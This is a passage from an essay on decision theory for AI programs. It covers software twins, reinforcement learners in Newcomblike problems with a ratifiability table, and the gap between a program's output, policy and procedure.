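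A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay proposed testing instead whether knowing one machine's output helps an agent work out the other's. The commenter imagines twins, one in a red room and one in a blue room, written in two programming languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. Either twin can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does, and that swapping "red" and "blue" throughout her reasoning leaves it valid, so if she cooperates, her twin will too. Because she relies on a proof rather than a statistical correlation, the test gives her no reason to treat a gene as if it were a twin. But the proof needs an exact translation, and Bentham's Bulldog asks about Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are only partly alike. An agent can estimate how often those two would agree, but EDT already uses estimates of that kind.

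Demski argued that other people besides FDT's supporters need an answer, because anyone who thinks that suffering depends on what a brain computes has to assume there is a fact about which computation it is running. He accepted that a successful account must not imply that the economy runs the agent's algorithm, and that this requirement is one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

### What learning programs learn

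The argument so far has treated a program's way of choosing as fixed, but many programs acquire theirs by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and come to favour those that have earned the most reward. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied what happens when the rewards depend on the program's policy as well as on its actions. For example, if a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days those are, and the car avoids accidents while its journeys take only slightly longer. If drivers learn that such cars are always careful, they cut in front of them more often, so the journeys take much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears.

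A policy here is the set of probabilities with which the program picks each action. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the policy but not the particular action. If the program takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, that box contains 10 with probability *p* and is otherwise empty. The second box always contains 5.

| Probability of one-boxing | Expected reward for one box | Expected reward for both | Average reward of the policy |
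|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing under every policy, but the policy of always one-boxing has the highest average reward.

Bell and colleagues considered learners that estimate the value of each action, keep trying all of them, and pick the one with the highest estimate more and more reliably. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that it uses only actions that are best given that policy. The only ratifiable policy in this problem is always taking both boxes, so the learner cannot settle on the policy that would earn it twice as much. A program that stopped experimenting could keep taking one box, but only if it had not learned how much two-boxing earns.

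Some learners never settle on a policy. In a version of the story about Death where fleeing carries no penalty and Death knows only the policy, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to pick each city half the time. A common type of learner almost always picks the action that currently looks best, so it cannot settle on an even mix. In another game, the learner plays rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that uses the same probabilities, and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In the experiments, learners of this type kept switching between actions, in longer and longer cycles.

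Bell and colleagues liken the policy to a decision and the action drawn from it to the act that the decision selects. The program's code produces every action, but it learns by comparing actions, while a designer who wants the highest average reward has to compare policies. The difference between judging acts and judging procedures therefore remains even within a single program.

The result depends on what the predictor tracks. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that unmodified learners reached the answer that maximises expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem is usually taken to be one-boxing. If each forecast matches the actual choice with a fixed accuracy, one-boxing earns more, and a learner can discover this without a theory of why. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI,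 because a program can choose at random, but anyone with its source code knows the probabilities of its choices.

Designers can try to avoid the problem by having a program learn the value of whole policies instead of actions, though Bell and colleagues did not know how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies learners designed to do well in the worst case, and one of its settings is Newcomb's problem. According to the paper, CDT and EDT both fail to capture the problem's causal structure.

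A designer can also change how the program earns its reward. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that wants only a high score from an overseer, who scores each choice by its expected utility. The agent's choices then depend on both its own decision theory and the overseer's, so its code alone does not fully explain them. Suppose the overseer uses EDT and cannot see into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. One-boxing then gets the higher score, and even an agent that follows CDT will take one box, because its choice causes its score.

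### Which gap closes

When a deterministic program runs on reliable hardware, its act cannot differ from its algorithm's output. If MacAskill's global theory favours one box as an output and two boxes as an act, the program can follow only one of these verdicts. If nobody ought to do what they cannot do, as Gitlesen argued about Jack, then the two verdicts cannot both be about what the program ought to do.

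This does not settle which verdict to reject. The software twins most strongly support judging the output by its effects everywhere, because neither twin can get the extra thousand that makes defecting attractive. The program that has lost its bet is a harder case, because backing out really would save it a dollar.

The distinction between a program's output and its whole function still matters when somebody responds to what the program would have done in other circumstances. The distinction between the function and the procedure that computes it matters for every real program, because all real programs use time or energy. If a program chooses at random, its policy is also distinct from the action it happens to pick.

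If the human brain is also deterministic, a person cannot depart from its workings, just as a program cannot depart from its code. But the procedures that philosophers recommend to people are usually rules or habits, which are a small part of those workings, and the rest of the brain can override them. That is how Jack could leave the choir screen. The same can be true of an AI system if its "algorithm" means a single planning component that other parts of the system can override.
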